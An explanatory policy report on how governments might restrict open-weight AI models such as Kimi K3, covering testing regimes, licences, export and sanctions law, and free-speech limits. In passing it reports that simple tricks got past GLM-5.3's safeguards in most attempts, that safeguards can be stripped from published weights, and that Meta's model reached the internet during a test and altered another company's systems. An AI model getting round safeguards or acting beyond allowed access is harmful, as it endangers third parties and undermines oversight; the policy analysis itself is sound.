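# Restricting the release of open-weight AI models: policy options and their effects on spread, prices and investor returns

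## What are open-weight models, and why might a government restrict them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights and has enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Meta popularised the practice for language models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to it with R1 in January 2025. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American systems, and officials in Washington began to argue over whether to restrict such models. Supporters of a restriction cite concerns about hackers and China, while critics reply that it would mostly shield American companies from cheaper rivals.

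### Three ways to get the same work done

A language model is essentially a large collection of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and generate text. Running the trained model on new material is called inference. Customers usually pay for inference by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and sellers quote prices in dollars per million tokens.

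An insurer that wants a model to read claims letters can buy access to a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer keeps the weights to itself and sets the price. The insurer sends its letters out and gets answers back.

The insurer can instead buy access to Kimi K3 from a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and often did not develop it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. The chipmaker Nvidia added K3 to its own service in August, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) carries a notice that Nvidia neither owns nor developed the model. If the insurer has a dispute with one host, it can move to another and keep using the same model.

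Or the insurer can download K3 and run it on its own servers. The letters then never leave the company, the insurer can adapt the model to its own claims, and no supplier can change or discontinue the version it relies on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

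Open-weight is a weaker term than open source. In *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. The software organisation Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can also carry conditions. As Willison noted, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

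A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This requires only access to those outputs, so a rival can distill a closed model by sending it many questions and training on the answers.

### Why nobody can recall published weights, and why few can run the largest

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor for misuse, ban customers, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these abilities when it publishes the weights, AISI explains, because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. Someone who has the weights can often easily undo even the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A law passed after release can punish people for using the files but can't recover copies they have already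 downloaded.

Running K3 is much harder than copying it. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means its designers divided most of it into 896 sub-networks called experts, only 16 of which process any one token. Each token therefore uses only about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because different tokens use different experts and the complete set has to stay loaded across the chips (AMD, 2026).

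AMD fitted K3 onto eight of its MI355X processors, with the weights filling about two thirds of each processor's memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits into one Nvidia DGX B300 server and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or roughly $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

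An insurer would need to process a lot of claims letters to justify that, so most firms that want K3 will probably use a host. Use of the largest open models therefore goes mainly through companies with offices and bank accounts, which a government can reach. This is less true of older levels of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier (the most capable models of the day) within a year or less.

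### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's score on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

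The size of the lag depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index and found an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from May 2026, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, Raschka's estimate of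 three months may be somewhat too low.

In cybersecurity, open models lag closed ones by about half a year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the leading open model in its comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its newer tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had models attack simulated computer networks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable.

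### Kimi K3 and the dispute in Washington

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. It accepts text and images, up to a million tokens at a time, and Moonshot built it for long programming jobs and office work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 48-hour run in which the model, working alone, designed a small chip and verified it in simulation. Moonshot acknowledges in the same announcement that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

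The benchmark table in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, supports this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for Sol. On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against Fable 5's 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these comparisons itself, but outside rankings were also favourable. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis's main index and first on a leaderboard for building web pages.

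K3 was much weaker at hacking. British and American government testers found it well behind the leading US models but ahead of other open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

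K3 was not unusually close to the frontier either. By Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind at launch, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in 2024. The alarm seems to have arisen because K3 was at once Chinese, free to download, nearly as good as the best American models and much cheaper, and had unsettled stock markets. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that American officials also immediately accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. The dates support Moonshot on Fable 5 specifically, since that model had come out only about five weeks before K3, and Lambert judged that it "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, but by September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

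### The motives for a restriction

The misuse argument for restricting open-weight models is that a dangerous ability, once published, is permanently available to everyone. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so its findings alone might not be convincing, but Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. After an intrusion at Hugging Face, which distributes many open models, the guardrails of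 an American closed model blocked the company's requests for help analyzing it, so staff used the open GLM-5.2 instead. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and on that view the value of a restriction depends on how much time it adds.

Rivalry with China is a separate reason for restrictions, and it applies only to Chinese models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Washington regards the lead in AI as a source of military and economic power. Since 2022 American export controls have limited the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can get, and releasing open weights partly makes up for the shortage. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that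 publishing the weights makes it possible to use the capacity other companies have built. American hosts can therefore run Chinese models on chips that Chinese laboratories can't buy. Officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which the White House said in April was happening on an "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Chan thinks it would be a mistake for the leading American laboratories to give up on open weights and let Chinese models become everyone's default.

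The third motive, raised mainly by critics, is to protect the commercial position of closed developers. If the insurer can get nearly the same work from any of several hosts, the developer of a closed model has less room to charge a premium. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that K3 "commoditizes frontier models". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Just Security argues that calling Chinese open models too risky and American ones safe uses safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". However, the companies' positions do not entirely fit this account. In a letter, 179 AI companies urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google, which both keep their best models closed, later joined it. Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a blanket ban on open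 weights and wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Publication, use and input restrictions

"Restricting open-weight models" can refer to very different rules. A publication restriction bans developers from publishing weights or sets conditions for doing so. It must take effect before a model is released, and it binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction. An American publication restriction would apply to Amazon's next Ergo model, but it would not directly bind Moonshot or remove any existing copies of K3.

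A use restriction covers hosting, buying or using a model whose weights are already public. This is the kind that would change the insurer's choices at once, because it would stop American hosts from selling K3 and make it illegal for the insurer to run K3 itself. People abroad could still download the weights, and criminals who already break hacking laws would have little reason to obey a ban on downloading them.

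An input restriction limits what developers need to build models, such as advanced chips or access to rival models for distillation. It leaves existing models available and can affect only the quality and number of future ones. The chip controls of 2022 are an example. They may have slowed Chinese laboratories by making computing power scarce, but in Chan's view that scarcity may also have made it more attractive for those laboratories to publish their weights.

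## How could a government stop or condition the publication of weights?

A government can ask or order developers to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights. It can also make them give the model to selected defenders first, require a licence, or forbid publication. As of December 2026, the United States only asks developers to submit models for testing, and only closed ones. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to test them, whether or not they publish the weights. Neither requires developers to get permission before publishing.

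### Voluntary testing and the American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets them. Agencies can't use the order to require a licence or permit for publishing models. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

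White House officials showed companies the detailed framework on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reported that the framework covers only models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. The framework also includes an explicit assurance that it does not restrict open models after release. Three more people described the exemption for open models to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

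Reports differ on which open models are exempt. Axios and Politico described an exemption for open models in general, while Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) described one for American open models. The difference probably matters little, since a Chinese laboratory has no reason to volunteer for review. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3.

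The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Officials said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Xinhua also reported that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House had still not released the framework's text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown.

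Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that companies cooperate because the government could otherwise impose export controls on them. The threat is credible because, ten days after Trump signed the order, an export-control letter led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. But such pressure works only on companies with a lot to lose in the United States. Amazon would feel it if the framework ever covered Ergo, but Moonshot would feel it much less.

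### Mandatory testing and the EU's exemption

A mandatory test would apply to every developer in the government's jurisdiction whose model crossed some threshold. In July the Congressional Research Service listed one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models.

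The EU already has a testing law, the AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying it to businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

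The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. K3 almost certainly exceeds that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller K2 on almost that many tokens in 2025.

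K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as open-source if some commercial users need a separate agreement, and Moonshot requires one from large companies that sell access to K3.

Under the EU AI Act, developers do the testing themselves and can then publish without waiting for approval. The Commission can later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could end access to a closed model within hours. It might also clear an open model's weights from download pages in Europe, but copies would remain on other people's machines. A foreign developer with no European business could also refuse to pay the fine.

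### Staged release to defenders

In a staged release, people who defend software get a model before the public does. The June order includes a voluntary version, in which the government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" for early access. OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

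A government could require developers to delay publishing a model's weights if the model reaches a set level on a capability test. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers for, say, sixty days before publishing them, while hospitals, banks and software makers used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The developer could not recall the weights once they were published, so the whole benefit would depend on what the defenders fixed in those sixty days.

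How many flaws defenders could fix with early access to an open model depends partly on which models they can already use. Open models trail closed ones by about half a year in hacking, so defenders with access to the best closed models could have found many of the same flaws months earlier. But not all defenders have useful access. Early access to an open model might help a company in the position of Hugging Face, whose requests were blocked by a closed model's guardrails, a good deal.

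Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, which gave everyone, including attackers, the same head start. An American staging rule could not have lengthened the delay or reserved early access for defenders without Moonshot's agreement.

### Licences and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer may not publish a model's weights until an agency agrees. The law has to define which models need a licence, usually by setting a threshold for training compute or capability, and both have problems. A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate the computing power for a training run before they start. But a company can use distillation to get strong abilities with less computing power, so a capable model could fall below the threshold. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, but it can only be checked once the model exists,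 and the result depends heavily on the test chosen. A threshold based on hacking ability, like the one in the June order, might have stopped GLM-5.3 but allowed K3, which is weak at hacking.

The United States came closest to a licence in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26 operations, so it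 might have fallen below the threshold even without the exemption for open weights.

BIS never enforced this rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and did so in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mostly about how Chinese companies use American chips located in other countries.

A ban would apply to the same developers as a licence but would give them no way to get permission to publish. Its main weakness is that the strongest open-weight model available in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and would still have been the strongest if American companies had published nothing. A ban on American publication would reduce the danger only if American open models became the most capable, or if China adopted a similar rule.

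Such a ban could also shift users toward Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes this argument and reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Universities and startups that can't afford to train a model, or to depend on a closed one, will build on whatever is open. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares open weights to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and thinks restrictions would guarantee that the next such foundation is not American. Downloads are a loose measure of use, as Just Security concedes, but it seems hard to dispute that a ban would move users toward Chinese models.

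MacCarthy proposes a narrower ban, on models that have failed a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that it could be enforced because people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the big American clouds, and American law can reach both. This would probably keep a banned model away from most ordinary companies, but determined attackers could still download it from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. MacCarthy accepts that companies and facilities abroad are the main gap, and hopes to close it through cooperation with China.

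### What American export law covers

Export law is American officials' quickest tool, because the Commerce Department can use it without a new statute or a public rulemaking. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June.

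To restrict weights under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department must first identify an export. A company exports an item when it sends it out of the country, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for these rules, since they are the technology itself. An American laboratory would be exporting unpublished weights if it emailed them to Shanghai, and would probably be making a deemed export if it let a Canadian employee in San Francisco open the file.

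The case for applying export controls to the sale of a model's answers is much weaker. The customer never sees the weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program, even though people can reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the June letter in court, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

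An exporter needs a licence only if a control applies to the item. The 2025 rule's control-list category for weights no longer exists, so Commerce would have to create a new one or rely on individual letters.

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, the export rules do not cover unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Posting it on a public website is enough. This exclusion appears to cover the weights of both Ergo and K3. Moonshot's licence limits the ways large companies may sell access to K3, but this is a condition on commercial use, not on further spread, so it would probably not change the result.

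The same regulation has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays controlled unless its source code is public and meets extra conditions, and BIS generally treats posting such software on a website that foreigners can reach as an export. Files that a machine can use directly to make a gun also stay controlled after someone posts them online. A third exception, for weights above some threshold, would make export law restrict their publication. Commerce wrote the existing exceptions by regulation and could try to do the same for weights, though developers would very likely sue.

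Export licences would be poorly suited to open weights in any case. The agency considers who will receive an item and where, but a developer that posts a file for everyone can't say who or where the recipients will be. Another Just Security essay argues that controls on open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of open access. An export licence requirement would therefore work almost exactly like a ban for open-weight developers.

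None of this applies directly to Moonshot, which exports nothing from the United States when it publishes from Beijing. An American who downloads K3 is importing it. Sanctions law reaches further, but Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to block "informational materials". Whether weights belong in that category is unsettled.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, believes that controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Given the rules above, these are probably the items that the exclusion for published material does not cover. Advanced chips are the obvious example, because they stay under control whatever happens to the weights, and weights that an American company has not yet published are another.

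### Are weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require a licence before someone speaks or publishes. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it.

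Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and sued when officials insisted on a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that the code was expression because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It also objected that the licensing system lacked clear standards, a firm time limit and proper review by a court. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the courts never issued a final ruling on the old system.

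Other courts reached mixed results. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington upheld the government's refusal to let an engineer freely export a disk of encryption code, even though officials had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a Midwestern appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The litigation provides good authority that source code is speech, but it did not settle whether the government may require a license to publish it.

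Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. People don't read them the way programmers read a program, and the *Bernstein* majority itself stressed that much software is not expressive. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publishing them is a normal way to share research. Even if weights are speech, the government might win, because the *Junger* court said that a rule aimed at what code does, rather than at the ideas in it, can stand if it serves a substantial government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Much would depend on how well officials could prove that publishing the weights is dangerous.

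The Bernstein opinion is a useful guide to the safeguards a licensing law would need, such as published criteria, a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. The August framework has a time limit but no public criteria. It raises fewer constitutional problems as long as it is voluntary and excludes open models. If officials made it compulsory for open models without publishing the criteria, they would repeat one of the faults the Bernstein majority found.

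Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but the amendment does protect Americans who want to read foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Corliss Lamont, one of the plaintiffs, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. An American who wanted to download K3 or pass it on could cite that case, although a court would first have to accept that weights are speech.

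### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case for equal testing in a statement. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, but wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) before any sufficiently capable model is released. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei worries most about biology, where a model might help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to them. Amodei thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

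MacCarthy uses an example from Meta to argue that open and closed models should be tested equally. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The August framework would exempt an open 1.2 from the government review that a closed 1.2 could go through. It is hard to see a safety reason for this exemption, since Meta could never withdraw the open version.

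MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Critics argue that testing open models is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them (giving them extra training). However, a closed developer usually controls the fine-tuning service and can cut off a customer who abuses it, which a developer can't do once it has published its weights. A distilled copy is also a different and often weaker model.

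The headline of Masnick's article charges that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The charge has some force if a model can pass the test only with safeguards that users can't remove. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and either model could help someone make a pathogen. The first company keeps its weights private, filters what users ask for, and passes. The second wants to publish its weights, but it fails because anyone could then remove its filters. It can pass only by making the model less capable or keeping the weights private, so the test in effect bans it from publishing the model at full capability.

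The consequences also depend on what the government can do when a model fails a test. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of frontier models that present unacceptable risks. A mandatory test combined with a power to block release is in practice a licensing requirement, even if Congress doesn't call it one.

That does not make the test unfair. Publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic is more dangerous than selling filtered access to it, and a good test should account for the difference. Amodei also points to research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in modules, which may make open models safer to publish. Masnick's objection is strongest when the abilities being tested are not very dangerous or are already available in models people can download.

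A test could allow for that by measuring how much a release would add to what is already public. Ergo would probably pass easily as long as K3.1 Pro is available, because withholding Ergo would deprive attackers of very little. But a single permissive developer, in China or anywhere else, could then raise the permitted level for everyone.

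## How could a government restrict hosting and use after publication?

Once a model like Kimi K3 is public, a government can no longer control who holds the weights, but it can still control much of what companies do with them, because companies sign contracts, keep records and have money to lose. The table shows what would probably remain legal if the United States applied each of six measures to K3.

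| Measure | Private person | Start-up | Large firm | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing ban | Any use | Any use, except in work for the government | Any use outside its government contracts | Sales to private customers |
| Supply-chain rule | Probably personal use | Only uses the rule leaves out | Only uses the rule leaves out | Nothing, if the rule bans hosting |
| Entity List | Downloading and any use | Downloading and any use | Downloading and any use, but no unlicensed exports to Moonshot | Hosting, and probably paying Moonshot for permission |
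| Host liability | Any use | Running K3 itself | Running K3 itself | Hosting, at its own risk |
| Official warning | Any use | Any use | Any use | Hosting |
| Order to hosts and download sites | Running a copy from elsewhere | Running a copy from elsewhere | Running a copy from elsewhere | Nothing the order covers |

### Government purchasing bans

A purchasing ban applies to government agencies and the companies that sell to them. Congress passed one in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Under the provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Pentagon must remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. Contractors may not use it in their work for the Pentagon. The defence secretary can waive the ban for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

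The mandatory part of the act's ban doesn't cover K3. The act only tells the secretary to consider excluding AI from companies based in China, and contractors have to exclude it only if the secretary does. Two law firms' papers, WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, describe a wider ban that includes AI from any company based in China.

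If the insurer from earlier handles claims for military families under a Pentagon contract, it can't use a DeepSeek model to read those families' letters, but it can use one for its other customers. Outsiders can't easily see which model it runs, so enforcement depends largely on paperwork. Freshfields expects that contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify compliance. A false certificate could expose the insurer to a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers, giving the insurer's own engineers a reason to report it.

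Congress wrote a stricter rule in its 2019 ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Agencies generally can't contract with a company that relies on the equipment anywhere in its business, even for unrelated work. Under a similar rule for AI, the insurer would have to choose between using Chinese models and keeping its Pentagon contract.

Two proposals from this autumn would extend the purchasing bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes one of them, the China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on October 1. It would bar all federal agencies from buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. A start-up could still build a product on K3 and sell it to hospitals, but not to a federal agency.

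The other proposal, section 1651 of the Senate's next defence bill, would require the Pentagon to exclude models made by listed Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by compressing, merging, fine-tuning or distilling a listed developer's model. This would stop a contractor from evading the ban by renaming K3. However, distillation leaves no copied file to find, so a contractor might not know that its American supplier had trained a model on K3's answers. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

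### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can use its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme to ban or set conditions on American dealings in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Commerce could use the programme to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. The programme's rules also cover use, so Commerce could probably stop the insurer from running K3 on its own servers.

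A government could ban one company's products or a whole category of technology, and the US Commerce Department has done both. In June 2024, it banned sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty. In January 2025, the department banned certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software for internet-connected cars. That rule applies to carmakers and importers, not drivers. A ban on Moonshot would follow the Kaspersky approach. A ban on Chinese models in hospitals would follow the car rule and would also cover Chinese developers founded later.

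The Kaspersky precedent fits Moonshot's own online service better than it fits K3's weights. Kaspersky's software had privileged access to customers' computers and kept receiving updates from the company. K3 can run entirely on American machines and send nothing to China, as Just Security acknowledges, so Commerce would have to argue that the model itself is dangerous. The evidence for this includes a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. That is a reason to keep R1 away from some programming work, but it is weak evidence that K3 is unsafe for reading claims letters.

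A supply-chain ban would also face a legal challenge. The programme rests mainly on a sanctions statute, which Congress has barred presidents from using to block "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Hosts would probably argue that weights are informational materials too, and it isn't clear who would win.

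### The Entity List and financial sanctions

The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) explains that the bureau has no jurisdiction over imports and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* is therefore misleading when it reports that adding Chinese laboratories to the list "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

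An American who downloads K3 is importing it, so listing Moonshot would not make the download illegal. The insurer could still run the model, and a host could still sell access to it. Neither could send Moonshot items covered by American export rules, such as chips or unpublished technical data, without a licence. An engineer who wrote code to make K3 run faster could generally post it publicly, because published software falls outside those rules, but would probably need a licence to email unpublished code to Moonshot.

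Large hosts would have an additional problem because they need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. Payments under such an agreement would not automatically break the export rules, but a host that also agreed to give Moonshot engineering help might need an export licence. The bureau treats any transaction with a listed company as a warning sign, so a cautious bank or legal department might reject the deal even if it were legal.

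Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. In the official notice, the government accuses Zhipu of advancing China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers need a licence to send it any item covered by the export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default. Zhipu replied that the listing would not substantially affect its business, according to Bloomberg (2025). Americans still use its models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, after its intrusion, turned to a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 compressed by Nvidia. Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have also integrated Zhipu's models.

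Treasury sanctions would go much further, because they generally bar Americans from dealing with a listed company or its property. If Treasury listed Moonshot, a large host could no longer pay the company or sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, so it would have to drop the model or breach the licence. The insurer doesn't need that agreement to run K3 for its own work. It is less certain whether it could still download the free weights, partly because the exception for informational materials might cover them.

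### Liability for hosts and official warnings

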